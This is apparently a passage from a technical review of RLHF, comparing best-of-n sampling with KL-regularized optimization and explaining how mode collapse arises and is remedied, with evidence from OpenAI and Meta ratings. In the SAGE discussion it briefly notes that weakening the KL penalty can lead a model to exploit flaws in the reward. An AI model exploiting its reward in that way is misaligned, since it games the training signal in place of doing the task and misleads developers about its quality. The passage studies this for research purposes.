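RLHF's optimal distribution multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, while best-of-n multiplies it by $nq^{n-1}$. Since $q^{n-1} = e^{(n-1)\log q}$, best-of-n is also an RLHF optimum, but for a different reward. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) shows that this reward is $\log q$, apart from a small correction for repeats, and that $\beta$ is $1/(n-1)$. For this reward, $n = 16$ corresponds to $\beta = 1/15$. Best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, so stretching or squeezing the scores without changing their order has no effect.

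The logarithm makes best-of-n especially good at avoiding bad answers. Dropping from the top of the ranking to the middle lowers $\log q$ by 0.69, while dropping from the middle to the first percentile lowers it by another 3.9. In the three-class example, the ordinary RLHF optimum reaches the same mean reward as best-of-16 at $\beta \approx 0.33$. Their divergences (1.55 and 1.57 nats) and shares of good answers (82% and 81%) are also nearly equal. But the RLHF optimum gives a bad answer about once in a hundred tries, and best-of-16 only once in 65,000. This advantage depends on an accurate reward model, since a large $n$ also gives an overrated bad answer more chances to appear and win.

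Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked which distribution has the highest win rate against the reference model for a given KL divergence. An answer's chance of beating a random answer from the reference model is its quantile $q$, so the win rate is the average of $q$. The usual formula, with $q$ as the reward, then gives the best distribution as proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{cq}$, where $c$ sets the strength. At the same KL divergence, best-of-n's win rate is less than one percentage point below the optimum. The gap is largest at $n = 2$, where the win rates are 66.7% for best-of-n and about 67.6% for the optimum. By $n = 16$, the win rates from their formulas differ by about a hundredth of a point.

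Two distributions can differ even when their win rates and divergences are nearly the same. Beirami and colleagues worked through a model whose three possible answers had probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Best-of-n and the RLHF optimum could assign quite different probabilities to these answers, yet their curves of win rate against divergence almost coincided. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, the two methods converge as answers get longer and $n$ grows exponentially with their length.

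Win rate also ignores how much better the winning answer is. Huang and colleagues had found best-of-n suboptimal for the expected true reward, measuring a reward model's errors by the squared difference from the true reward. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead count how often the reward model ranks a pair of answers incorrectly, and prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ achieves an optimal win rate. The results don't conflict, because they use different assumptions and goals. The two goals coincide when answers are simply right or wrong, but for advice, where one bad answer may do far more harm than another, a high win rate is a poor guide to how bad the worst answers are.

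### Training on the selected answers

A developer can avoid generating $n$ samples for every reply by selecting answers during training instead. The simplest method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which Meta used for its Llama 2 chat models. The developer samples many answers to each training prompt, scores them with a reward model, and fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answers, using the same loss as in SFT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Basics* (Lambert, 2024), an early draft of the textbook, lists successful settings as 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, with temperatures between about 0.7 and 1.0.

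The developer can keep the best answer to each prompt or the highest-scoring answers overall. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, taking the top five scores overall selects two answers to one prompt and none to another, whose best answer scores only 0.6. Selecting this way can therefore leave hard prompts out of the training data. Lambert also suggests training a second copy of the model on randomly chosen answers from the same pool. If the model trained on the selected answers does no better than this copy, the reward model's selection wasn't useful.

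With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a model trained to imitate the best of n answers would reproduce the best-of-n distribution exactly. Actual results have been weaker. Gui and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt from Pythia-2.8B on a dialogue task and a summarization task. Fine-tuning on the best answer to each prompt improved the model only marginally. They attribute this to inefficient use of data, since the method discards the other seven answers.

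The paper's own method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst of the eight answers. It trains the model to widen the gap between the best and worst answers' log-probabilities by as much as best-of-8 would, about 18 nats on average. A second term keeps the best answer probable, because the gap could otherwise widen while both answers became less likely. One of the resulting dialogue models won about 85% of comparisons with the reference model, close to the 89% limit for true best-of-8. Models trained with DPO or a variant of it could match BoNBoN's win rate, but their answers were up to nearly twice as long. The same off-the-shelf reward model ranked the training answers and judged the results, so the win rates don't directly measure what people would prefer.

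### Distilling the whole distribution

Other methods train the model to match the best-of-n distribution, $\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}$, more directly. The result depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Imitating winners minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which averages over the answers best-of-n would give. Suppose that 20% of the time a trained model gives an answer best-of-n would never give, and that the rest of the time its answers follow the best-of-n distribution exactly. This divergence is then only 0.22 nats. The reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{BoN}})$, averages over the trained model's own answers, so the same 20% makes it infinite. The reverse direction penalizes bad answers much more heavily, but it penalizes missing good ones only lightly. If a model never gave answers that make up half of best-of-n's probability, and doubled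 the probability of the rest, its reverse divergence would be just 0.69 nats.

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) uses PPO to minimize the reverse divergence. The method first estimates each answer's quantile by sampling other answers from the reference model. About 250 samples per prompt gave stable estimates, and 32 gave competitive results. A larger $n$ doesn't require more samples, because $n$ is only a number in the objective.

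They first tested the method on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, by training it to write positive film reviews. They trained models at many strengths with each method, then counted how many from each method offered the best trade-offs between divergence and quality. Variational best-of-n produced half of these models, whether quality was measured by win rate or by average reward. Standard RLHF with PPO produced 4% by win rate and 33% by average reward. Best-of-n sampling itself did better than any of the trained models.

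On summaries of Reddit posts, Amini and colleagues set $n = 100$ and used a separate, larger reward model as the judge. Variational best-of-n beat PPO significantly at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, and the two had similar win rates at higher temperatures. True best-of-100 again did best at every temperature. One example, a post about a couple stuck in a rut, shows the same order as the overall results. The SFT model's summary scored 3.08, PPO's 4.59, variational best-of-n's 6.79 and true best-of-100's 9.18. Training therefore gave the model some, but not all, of the benefit of best-of-100 while generating one summary per post instead of 100.

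Sessa and colleagues' method, BOND, minimizes a weighted mix of the two divergences. In tests on news summaries with $n = 8$, an equal mix made both divergences from the best-of-8 distribution small, while training on either one alone mainly reduced that one. The equal mix also raised the answers' ranks about as much as training on the reverse divergence alone, and much more than imitating winners did.

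### What repeated rounds add

A round of distillation trains a model to match the best-of-n distribution of the model it starts from, so even a perfect round can't do better than that. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that further improvement takes more rounds, each starting from the model that the last one produced. Taking the best of two answers that are each already the best of two is the same as taking the best of four, so in theory four perfect rounds of best-of-2 match best-of-16, and ten match best-of-1,024. In BOND's summarization tests, the runs with a fixed $n$ of 4, 8 or 16 stopped improving, the smallest $n$ first, while the repeated version continued to improve.

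The practical version, J-BOND, needs only three samples per prompt at each step. One comes from the model in training and two from the "anchor", a slowly updated average of its recent versions. The model learns to imitate the better of the two anchor answers, and its own answer receives a penalty of $\log 16$ if it scores below both. A median answer scores below both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is $\frac{1}{4}\log 16 = \log 2$, which matches the $\log q$ reward. On Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved a better trade-off between reward and divergence than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at each of four values of $\beta$. Google used J-BOND to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1.

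Even if every round worked perfectly, repeated rounds would only select among the original model's answers, with a very large effective $n$. If a good answer starts with a probability of 1%, seven perfect rounds of best-of-2 would raise it to 72%, the same as taking the best of 128. Real training makes such strong selection practical because good answers become more common in the samples after each round. A model that beats best-of-16 of its starting point may therefore have learned only to select more strongly among the answers it could already give.

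Best-of-n would need about 700,000 samples for an even chance of finding the one-in-a-million answer discussed earlier. Twenty perfect rounds of training on best-of-2 picks would raise that answer's probability to 65%. But the first round would raise it only to two in a million, so a real training run would have to rely on gains carried over from similar answers. Best-of-n has no such gains because it leaves the model unchanged.

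Some researchers still use best-of-n after training, so they train the model to do well under it. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) does this by rewarding the best score in a group of samples rather than the average. Bad samples don't lower this reward if another sample is good, and trying different approaches helps because sixteen copies of the same answer are no better than one.

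## Why the same objective also removes good alternatives

RLHF's optimal distribution can put nearly all of its probability on one answer even when others are almost as good. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the objective itself causes this narrowing, which researchers have often blamed on poor exploration or a badly chosen penalty. Korbak and colleagues had already made this point about maximizing reward without a KL penalty, and GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is often narrow with a penalty too.

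GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal if every high-reward answer has a high probability. Under common settings, the optimum often isn't multimodal. Their argument for this uses the earlier formula for the ratio between two answers' probabilities at the optimum.

### Small gaps and equal scores

Suppose the reference model gives two answers the same probability, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeler would choose the higher-scoring answer only 52.5% of the time. The optimum makes the higher-scoring answer $e^{0.1/\beta}$ times as probable as the other. This ratio is about 1.1 at $\beta = 1$, 2.7 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 22,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, it exceeds $10^{43}$. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus doesn't help, because the ratio still grows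 exponentially with the reward gap.

If two answers earn equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. Suppose half of a reference model's answers to a math problem are wrong, 45% use one correct method and 5% use another. If training removes all the errors and rewards both methods equally, they end up with 90% and 10% of the answers. The rarer method is twice as common as before, but a user will still usually see the other one.

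GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of the objective because a good answer stays rare. But the correct answers are as varied among themselves as they were before training, so no variety is lost. If a trained model's correct answers are less varied than the reference model's, the cause must be either unequal rewards or the training process.

When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, $\beta$ determines which is more probable after training. They are equally probable when $\beta$ equals the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a common answer had a reward of 0.75, and an answer about 6.7 times rarer had a reward of 1. By this formula, the switch should occur at $\beta \approx 0.132$, and the trained model switched from the common answer to the better one between $\beta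 = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

### How a modest majority becomes near-certainty

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, and the same exponential turns a modest majority into near-certainty. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider two possible answers, one of which a fraction $p$ of raters prefer. The optimum for RLHF or DPO is then

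$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

with $1-p$ in place of $p$ for the other answer. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, a 60/40 split produces odds of $1.5^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are about 58 to 1, and at $\beta = 0.01$ they are about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to 1. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of $\beta$ between these two values.

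| Raters who prefer the answer | Its probability at $\beta = 1$ | At $\beta = 0.1$ | At $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the optimum would pick one of two synonyms nearly every time, even if people had no strong preference. Whether it does depends on $\beta$ and on how evenly people's preferences are split. A 51/49 split becomes only 60/40 at $\beta = 0.1$, and an exact tie leaves the reference ratio unchanged.

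Losing the minority answer can also reduce a model's ability to solve hard problems. In another of their examples, 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but one hard problem needs coordinates. A model that used coordinates 40% of the time would almost certainly try them at least once in sixteen attempts. At $\beta = 0.1$ the share falls to 1.7%, and the chance of at least one such attempt in sixteen falls to about 24%. This calculation treats each method as a single answer with one score, whereas a real reward model scores every solution separately and may give coordinate solutions higher scores on a problem that needs them.

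Amplifying the majority can also be useful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that researchers think much of this disagreement is random error. If 60% of raters choose the correct answer and the rest make a mistake, the model should give the correct answer far more than 60% of the time. But the formula amplifies the majority just as much when the other 40% have different tastes.

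### What a strong penalty preserves

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that if the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability and $\beta$ is above zero, the optimal model also gives every answer a nonzero probability. It concludes that the model can't collapse onto a few answers. But the proof only rules out probabilities of exactly zero. The optimal model can still make one answer $10^{43}$ times less likely than its rival, and that answer will never appear in practice.

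A large $\beta$ preserves much of the reference model's spread. At $\beta = 1$, the 60/40 split does not change. However, the penalty preserves bad answers as well as good ones. In the earlier three-class example, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ still gave a bad answer one time in five. GX-Chen and colleagues saw the same trade-off in their simulations, where a higher $\beta$ covered more of the good answers but left more probability on poor ones.

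According to the RLHF Book lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models already used a target divergence. But a limit on the total divergence gives good alternatives only limited protection, because dropping them adds little divergence. Going from two equally likely good answers to one adds only 0.69 nats, while removing every answer that wasn't good took 2.3 nats in the three-class example. A limit loose enough to allow that much improvement also allows substantial narrowing on prompts that need less improvement.

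### Raters' preference for familiar text

A reward model that predicts people's choices accurately can still narrow the output if people favor familiar wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They link it to findings in psychology that people tend to like things they have seen before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They model the reward as

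$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the answer's actual usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally useful answers, the bias has the same effect as lowering the temperature, but on whole answers instead of single tokens. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2, so an answer that was three times as common as another becomes nine times as common.

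To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the answer to which a base model assigned a higher average probability per token also had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with another base model, GLM 4.5. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality raised the odds of being rated more helpful by 42% to 47%, so an answer that much more typical than the other in its pair would be rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

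They also tested five smaller base models on 2,500 pairs of answers from each of four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the datasets, so not all of this evidence is about human preferences.

The HelpSteer result may overstate the bias, because answers with equal correctness ratings can still differ in clarity or organization. A clearly written answer may be both more predictable and more useful, so part of $\alpha$ may reflect quality.

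The estimates also don't fit directly into the formula, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. The exponent is then about 1.06 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 1.57 at $\beta = 0.01$. The measured bias would therefore narrow the distribution of long answers slightly at the top of the usual range of $\beta$ and considerably at the bottom.

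### How training can narrow the output further

A training run can also lose good answers that the optimum of its objective would keep. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simplified run that samples answers from a base model, rewards the correct ones it finds and treats every other answer as worth zero. With sixteen samples, a correct answer with a probability of 1% has only a 15% chance of appearing. If it doesn't appear, it loses probability to the correct answers that do. Gai and colleagues call this selection bias. The loss could compound in a longer run, since a rarer answer is less likely to appear in the next batch.

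They also describe a "reinforcement bias," in which a correct answer's probability rises in proportion to its starting value. If training doubles the probability of every correct answer, one at 40% gains 40 percentage points and one at 4% gains 4. The first is still ten times as likely as the second, so this is the equal-reward case again. Of the two biases, only selection bias reduces variety among the correct answers.

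Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that narrowing can happen even when training finds every answer. They consider a model that chooses among a fixed set of answers through a softmax, and they increase its average reward by gradient ascent with no KL penalty. If $a_i$ is answer $i$'s reward minus the current average, the probabilities change according to

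$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

An answer's own probability multiplies its update, so the more common of two equally good answers becomes even more common relative to the other. Suppose one correct answer starts at 45%, another at 15%, and the remaining 40% are errors. Under the equation, by the time errors have fallen to 1%, the ratio between the correct answers has grown from 3 to 1 to about 16 to 1. The less common one has fallen to about 6%, even though it received the maximum reward throughout. At the RLHF optimum, the ratio would still be 3 to 1, and the less common answer would have about 25%.

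Sinha and colleagues' equation shows collapse under ordinary gradient steps on the softmax's inputs, which introduce the extra factor of $p$. It doesn't support their broader conclusion that maximizing average reward makes collapse inevitable, because average reward also rises along the path of optimal distributions described earlier, where equally rewarded answers keep their ratio. A KL penalty also pulls the ratio back toward its reference value, though a weak penalty may have little effect before training stops. TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023) had already suspected the update rule in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*. They proposed a variant that moves the model only a fixed amount for a given reward. It avoided collapse in their tests, but it was unclear whether it would settle on a stable result.

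An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows that training can narrow a model's output more than the objective requires. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2, and gave both answers a reward of 1. At the optimum, the two numbers would have kept their original ratio. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which was more likely at the start. The objective can't explain a run that settled on 2, because the optimum would still have favored 1.

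### Restoring variety by changing the reward

Each of these explanations implies a remedy. If a remedy restores variety without lowering quality, the narrowing wasn't necessary to make answers more consistent.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward of every answer that scores above a chosen threshold. It takes the most common good answer, $z$, as an anchor and gives each good answer $y$ the reward

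$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

Rarer good answers receive a larger bonus, which exactly offsets their lower reference probability, so the optimum gives all good answers the same probability. Bad answers keep their original rewards. On the 1-or-2 task, many MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often and were as accurate as runs with ordinary training.

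They also trained a chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, on real user prompts to compare MARA with RLOO, a standard algorithm that measures each answer's reward relative to the average reward of the other samples. A separate reward model scored the trained models' answers to a set of creative prompts.

| | Reward used in training | Separate reward model | Number of distinct answers | Embedding-based diversity |
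|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA barely reduced training reward, and the separate reward model scored its answers higher. The version with the reversed penalty, which averages over the reference model's answers, also gave more distinct answers than RLOO. The usual version's gain in distinct answers was about the size of the statistical error. Neither version restored embedding-based diversity to its starting level.

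Gai and colleagues' method, differential smoothing, makes a similar change for questions whose answers can be checked. It subtracts $\gamma \log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)$ from the reward of correct answers only. At the optimum, the probabilities of correct answers are proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)^{1-\gamma/\beta}$. Differential smoothing therefore lowers the exponent that typicality bias raises above 1. When $\gamma = \beta$, the exponent is zero and all correct answers are equally likely, as with MARA.

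Applying the same bonus to wrong answers makes it less effective. In Gai and colleagues' tests, a bonus on all answers helped with Countdown, a number puzzle with many solutions, but reduced performance on a set of competition math problems with fewer solutions. Differential smoothing made single tries more reliable (pass@1) and repeated tries more useful (pass@k) on both kinds of task, in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The largest gain over ordinary training was 6.7%. Much of the narrowing under ordinary training was therefore unnecessary on these tasks.

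Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often the same answer appears in the current group of samples, which cancels the factor of $p$ in their equation. They tested this on grids with several equally rewarded regions, using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares answers within a group. On a two-dimensional grid, ordinary GRPO settled on one region even with an entropy bonus. Their version covered all the regions and reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the distance fell less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

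With graded rewards, this correction could lower quality, because it makes each answer's probability proportional to its reward. An answer with half the top reward would appear half as often as the best one, and many such answers could together appear more often than the best. The method also needs a way to tell when two samples count as the same answer. This is easy for a final number but harder for an essay, since two long texts are almost never identical.

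### Separating variety from closeness to the reference model

The KL penalty combines a reward for entropy with a penalty for answers that the reference model finds unlikely. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two parts separate weights. If $\lambda$ is the weight on entropy and $\beta$ the weight on closeness to the reference model, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\lambda}\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

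Setting $\lambda = \beta$ gives ordinary RLHF or DPO. Raising $\lambda$ acts like a higher temperature on whole answers. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, a 60/40 preference between equally common answers becomes about 88/12 instead of 98/2. At $\lambda = 1$ it stays at 60/40. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't change the ranking of whole answers, whereas raising the token temperature can introduce one odd word that makes the rest of the text go wrong.

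Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, with DPO and with their own method. For a given level of diversity, their method produced better answers than the DPO model sampled at a higher token temperature, on all nine combinations of quality and diversity measures. It also beat every alternative sampling method they tried on six of the nine. Quality still fell when they increased diversity enough.

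Their math tests, on a related model, show the harm more directly. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and settings with more variety did worse on a single try. On the hardest grade-school problems, their method beat standard DPO by 10% with 128 tries, and it matched DPO's 128-try result with 84. Unlike differential smoothing, their method spreads probability over wrong answers as well as right ones, which may explain why it improved results over repeated tries but worsened them on the first.

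Developers can also weaken the KL penalty or replace it with another divergence measure. *SAGE* (2026) reports that such changes can improve pass@k in RLVR, but weakening the penalty often makes training unstable, lowers pass@1 or leads the model to exploit flaws in the reward. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li et al. (2026) continue to compare the model with its initial version but use a different divergence, and they report higher pass@1 and pass@k on math and database queries. GX-Chen and colleagues consider the type of KL penalty less important than its strength and the rewards, since either direction of KL can have a narrow optimum. These positions are compatible if the choice of divergence mainly affects what the model loses during training.

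### Asking for several answers, and training on several methods

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, verbalized sampling, that needs no further training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. They reason that the most typical response to this request is a varied list, even if the most typical response to a request for one joke is always the same joke.

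In the paper's creative writing tests, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. With a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, it retained about 67% of the base model's diversity after DPO, compared with 24% for ordinary requests. The simplest version of the method somewhat lowered writing quality, as judged by another model, especially in smaller models. A version that asked the model to reason first improved quality in larger models.

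Most of the benefit of asking for a list with probabilities may come from asking for a list. Zhang and colleagues asked 40 questions that each have many correct answers, such as "Name a US state," and collected 100 responses to each. Ordinary requests produced 10% of the possible correct answers, requests for a list produced 64%, and requests for a list with probabilities produced 67%. Accuracy fell from 100% to 96% with either kind of list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities had no consistent advantage. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers when asked for all of them and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

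These results show that a model can still produce many answers that it rarely gives to an ordinary request. They don't show that typicality bias caused the narrowing, because a model can avoid repeating earlier items in a list whatever the cause. Someone who asks for only one joke will still usually get the same one each time.

*Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Compute Scaling* builds in variety during training, using either separate specialist models or one model with a different prefix for each way of reasoning. It then divides the samples among the specialists or prefixes. If a problem needs coordinate geometry, for example, half the tries could use that method even if the model would rarely choose it unprompted. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B this way made repeated sampling four times as efficient as it was with standard training and raised the model's maximum pass@k. A version that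 sorted the training data into groups automatically, without labels, brought gains of up to 10% on some datasets. The method also improved pass@k after reinforcement learning, including for models whose training already encouraged diversity. These pass@k gains show that a varied set of tries solves more problems, though they don't establish that any single try is better.

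## Ratings of answers before and after RLHF

Most of the early evidence that RLHF improves individual answers comes from developers who had people rate answers from before and after training. OpenAI published two such comparisons, in 2020 and 2022, and Meta published one in 2023. The models they tested were far weaker than current assistants, but few later reports compare an SFT model with its RLHF successor in as much detail.

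### Summaries and instructions

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They fine-tuned the models on summaries that writers had added to their posts, collected about 65,000 comparisons from hired labelers, trained a reward model on those comparisons and ran PPO with a KL penalty. Labelers then chose between a model's summary and the post writer's. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters and 43% of the time for a supervised model ten times that size.

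Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave a 7 to 45% of the summaries from the RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 20% of those from the supervised model and 23% of those by the posts' writers. The supervised model did about as well as the examples it imitated. Stiennon and colleagues note that imitation rewards a model for giving probability to every example, including the poor ones. Excellent summaries became more common after RLHF, but the share of 7s doesn't measure what happened to the worst ones.

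All of these summaries came from greedy decoding, which worked better than higher temperatures. The gain is therefore unlikely to come only from RLHF making sampling less random, because the supervised model already took the most likely token every time. Each model also gave only one summary per post under greedy decoding, so the ratings don't measure how much quality varies when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly.

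The 6.7-billion-parameter model ended up 14 nats from its supervised starting point, a large shift compared with about 2 nats for the strongest shift in the three-class example. By the usual formula, best-of-n would need about 3 million samples per post to move that far. But when Stiennon and colleagues matched best-of-n and PPO on average reward, labelers found the summaries similar in quality. PPO had moved further from the supervised model, so some of its shift did not improve quality.

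More human work also went into the RLHF model. Labelers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and the team couldn't afford to have them spend as long writing better examples for a supervised model. Some of the gain may come from that extra work rather than from reinforcement learning.

Ouyang and colleagues made a similar comparison for general requests, using prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. They included a version of GPT-3 with a prefix that prompted it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers competed to find the best prefix, spending an hour each, and the team used the prefix with the highest reward score.

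| Opponent of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT | Comparisons InstructGPT won |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with the prefix | 71% |
| SFT model | 73% |

A good prefix alone removed much of GPT-3's disadvantage. From worst to best, the overall ranking was plain GPT-3, prompted GPT-3, the SFT model and the RLHF models. InstructGPT beat the SFT model by a substantial margin, but its margin over prompted GPT-3 was the same within statistical error, so the win rates don't show precisely how much prompting, SFT and RLHF each contributed to the total gain. Labelers who had produced no training data ranked the models similarly, although usually only one person judged each comparison.

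Reductions in bad answers are harder to attribute to RLHF. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%, but that difference includes the effect of SFT. On a toxicity test, the SFT model was less toxic than all the others, including the RLHF model. Labelers also liked its continuations least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that many were very short or degenerate.

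"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" also includes a rare result from repeated sampling. When asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 answered about half the time. In the printed sample, it gave four multiple-choice options and no answer. InstructGPT's printed reply explains the list directly, though not quite correctly.

### Llama 2: why comparisons might remove bad answers

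*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's report on its Llama 2 models, directly describes RLHF as shifting the distribution of a model's answers. It observes that even skilled annotators write answers of uneven quality. A model fine-tuned on those answers learns the whole range, including the worst of them, and its best work is limited by what the best annotators can write. People are arguably more consistent at judging which of two answers is better than at writing one, so the reward model quickly learns to give poor answers low scores, and training makes them rarer. People can also recognize an answer that is better than any they could have written, so the model can improve on the examples it was trained on.

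The accuracy of Meta's reward models fits this account. The helpfulness reward model gave the higher score to the answer annotators preferred 81% of the time when they had called it "significantly better," but only 55% of the time, close to chance, when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. For the safety reward model, the figures were 94% and 55%. Such a reward clearly penalizes bad answers but is very noisy for choosing among good ones.

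Even that noise would matter at the optimum of the objective. For its largest models, Meta rescaled the rewards to a standard size and set $\beta$ to 0.005. A reward gap of a tenth of a standard deviation would then multiply the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. PPO ran for only 200 to 400 iterations, so the models probably stayed far from that optimum.

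Touvron and colleagues plot the reward scores of successive versions of the chat model, from SFT toward RLHF. The distribution shifts toward higher scores and its low end shrinks, and they describe the worst answers as "progressively removed." Most of these versions used rejection sampling, and PPO was added only near the end. As with summaries, the two kinds of training also used very different amounts of human work. SFT used 27,540 written examples, while the reward models used about 1.4 million comparisons.

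Training pushes these scores up directly, so higher scores alone don't show that answers are better. To check the scores, Meta had three annotators rate each answer in a set from 1 to 7. The average reward score rose with the human rating for both helpfulness and safety. This supports using the scores to track typical quality, but it is a weaker check for rare bad answers that score well.

The results also depended on the judge. Meta's own reward models favored Llama 2 over ChatGPT by a wider margin than GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 preferred the latest version of Llama 2 more than 60% of the time. Human raters, using a different set of prompts, judged the 70-billion-parameter model close to even with ChatGPT, with 36% wins and 31.5% ties, leaving about 32.5% losses.

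### The thinning tail of safety scores

Two of Meta's plots show the tail of bad answers directly, but neither compares an SFT model with an RLHF model. The first compares two RLHF checkpoints, one trained with adversarial prompts (written to provoke unsafe answers) and one without. The checkpoint trained with them had fewer safety scores near zero and roughly the same distribution of helpfulness scores.

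In the second, Touvron and colleagues trained six models on the same 900,000 helpfulness examples and varied the amount of safety data from none to all of about 100,000 examples. More safety data raised the average safety score and gradually eliminated the lowest scores, while average helpfulness stayed constant. They say they varied the data in the RLHF stage, but they cite the training recipe for SFT and start from the pretrained model. The result is therefore better evidence for the effect of safety data than for the effect of reinforcement learning.

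The scale of the scores can also exaggerate how much they have narrowed. Meta's reward models pass their raw scores through a sigmoid, which squeezes them between 0 and 1. Raw scores of −1 and 1 become 0.27 and 0.73, a gap of 0.46. If training added 3 to both raw scores, they would become 0.88 and 0.98, a gap of only 0.10, although the raw gap would still be 2. The same shift would also shrink a tail of scores near zero. The bad answers would have improved, but the narrower gap isn't evidence that the answers have become more alike in quality.

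Checking for low scores also misses many unsafe answers. Meta's safety reward model scored only 55% of the unsafe answers in its test set below the threshold used for filtering during PPO. A model could have almost no answers below that threshold and still give some unsafe ones.

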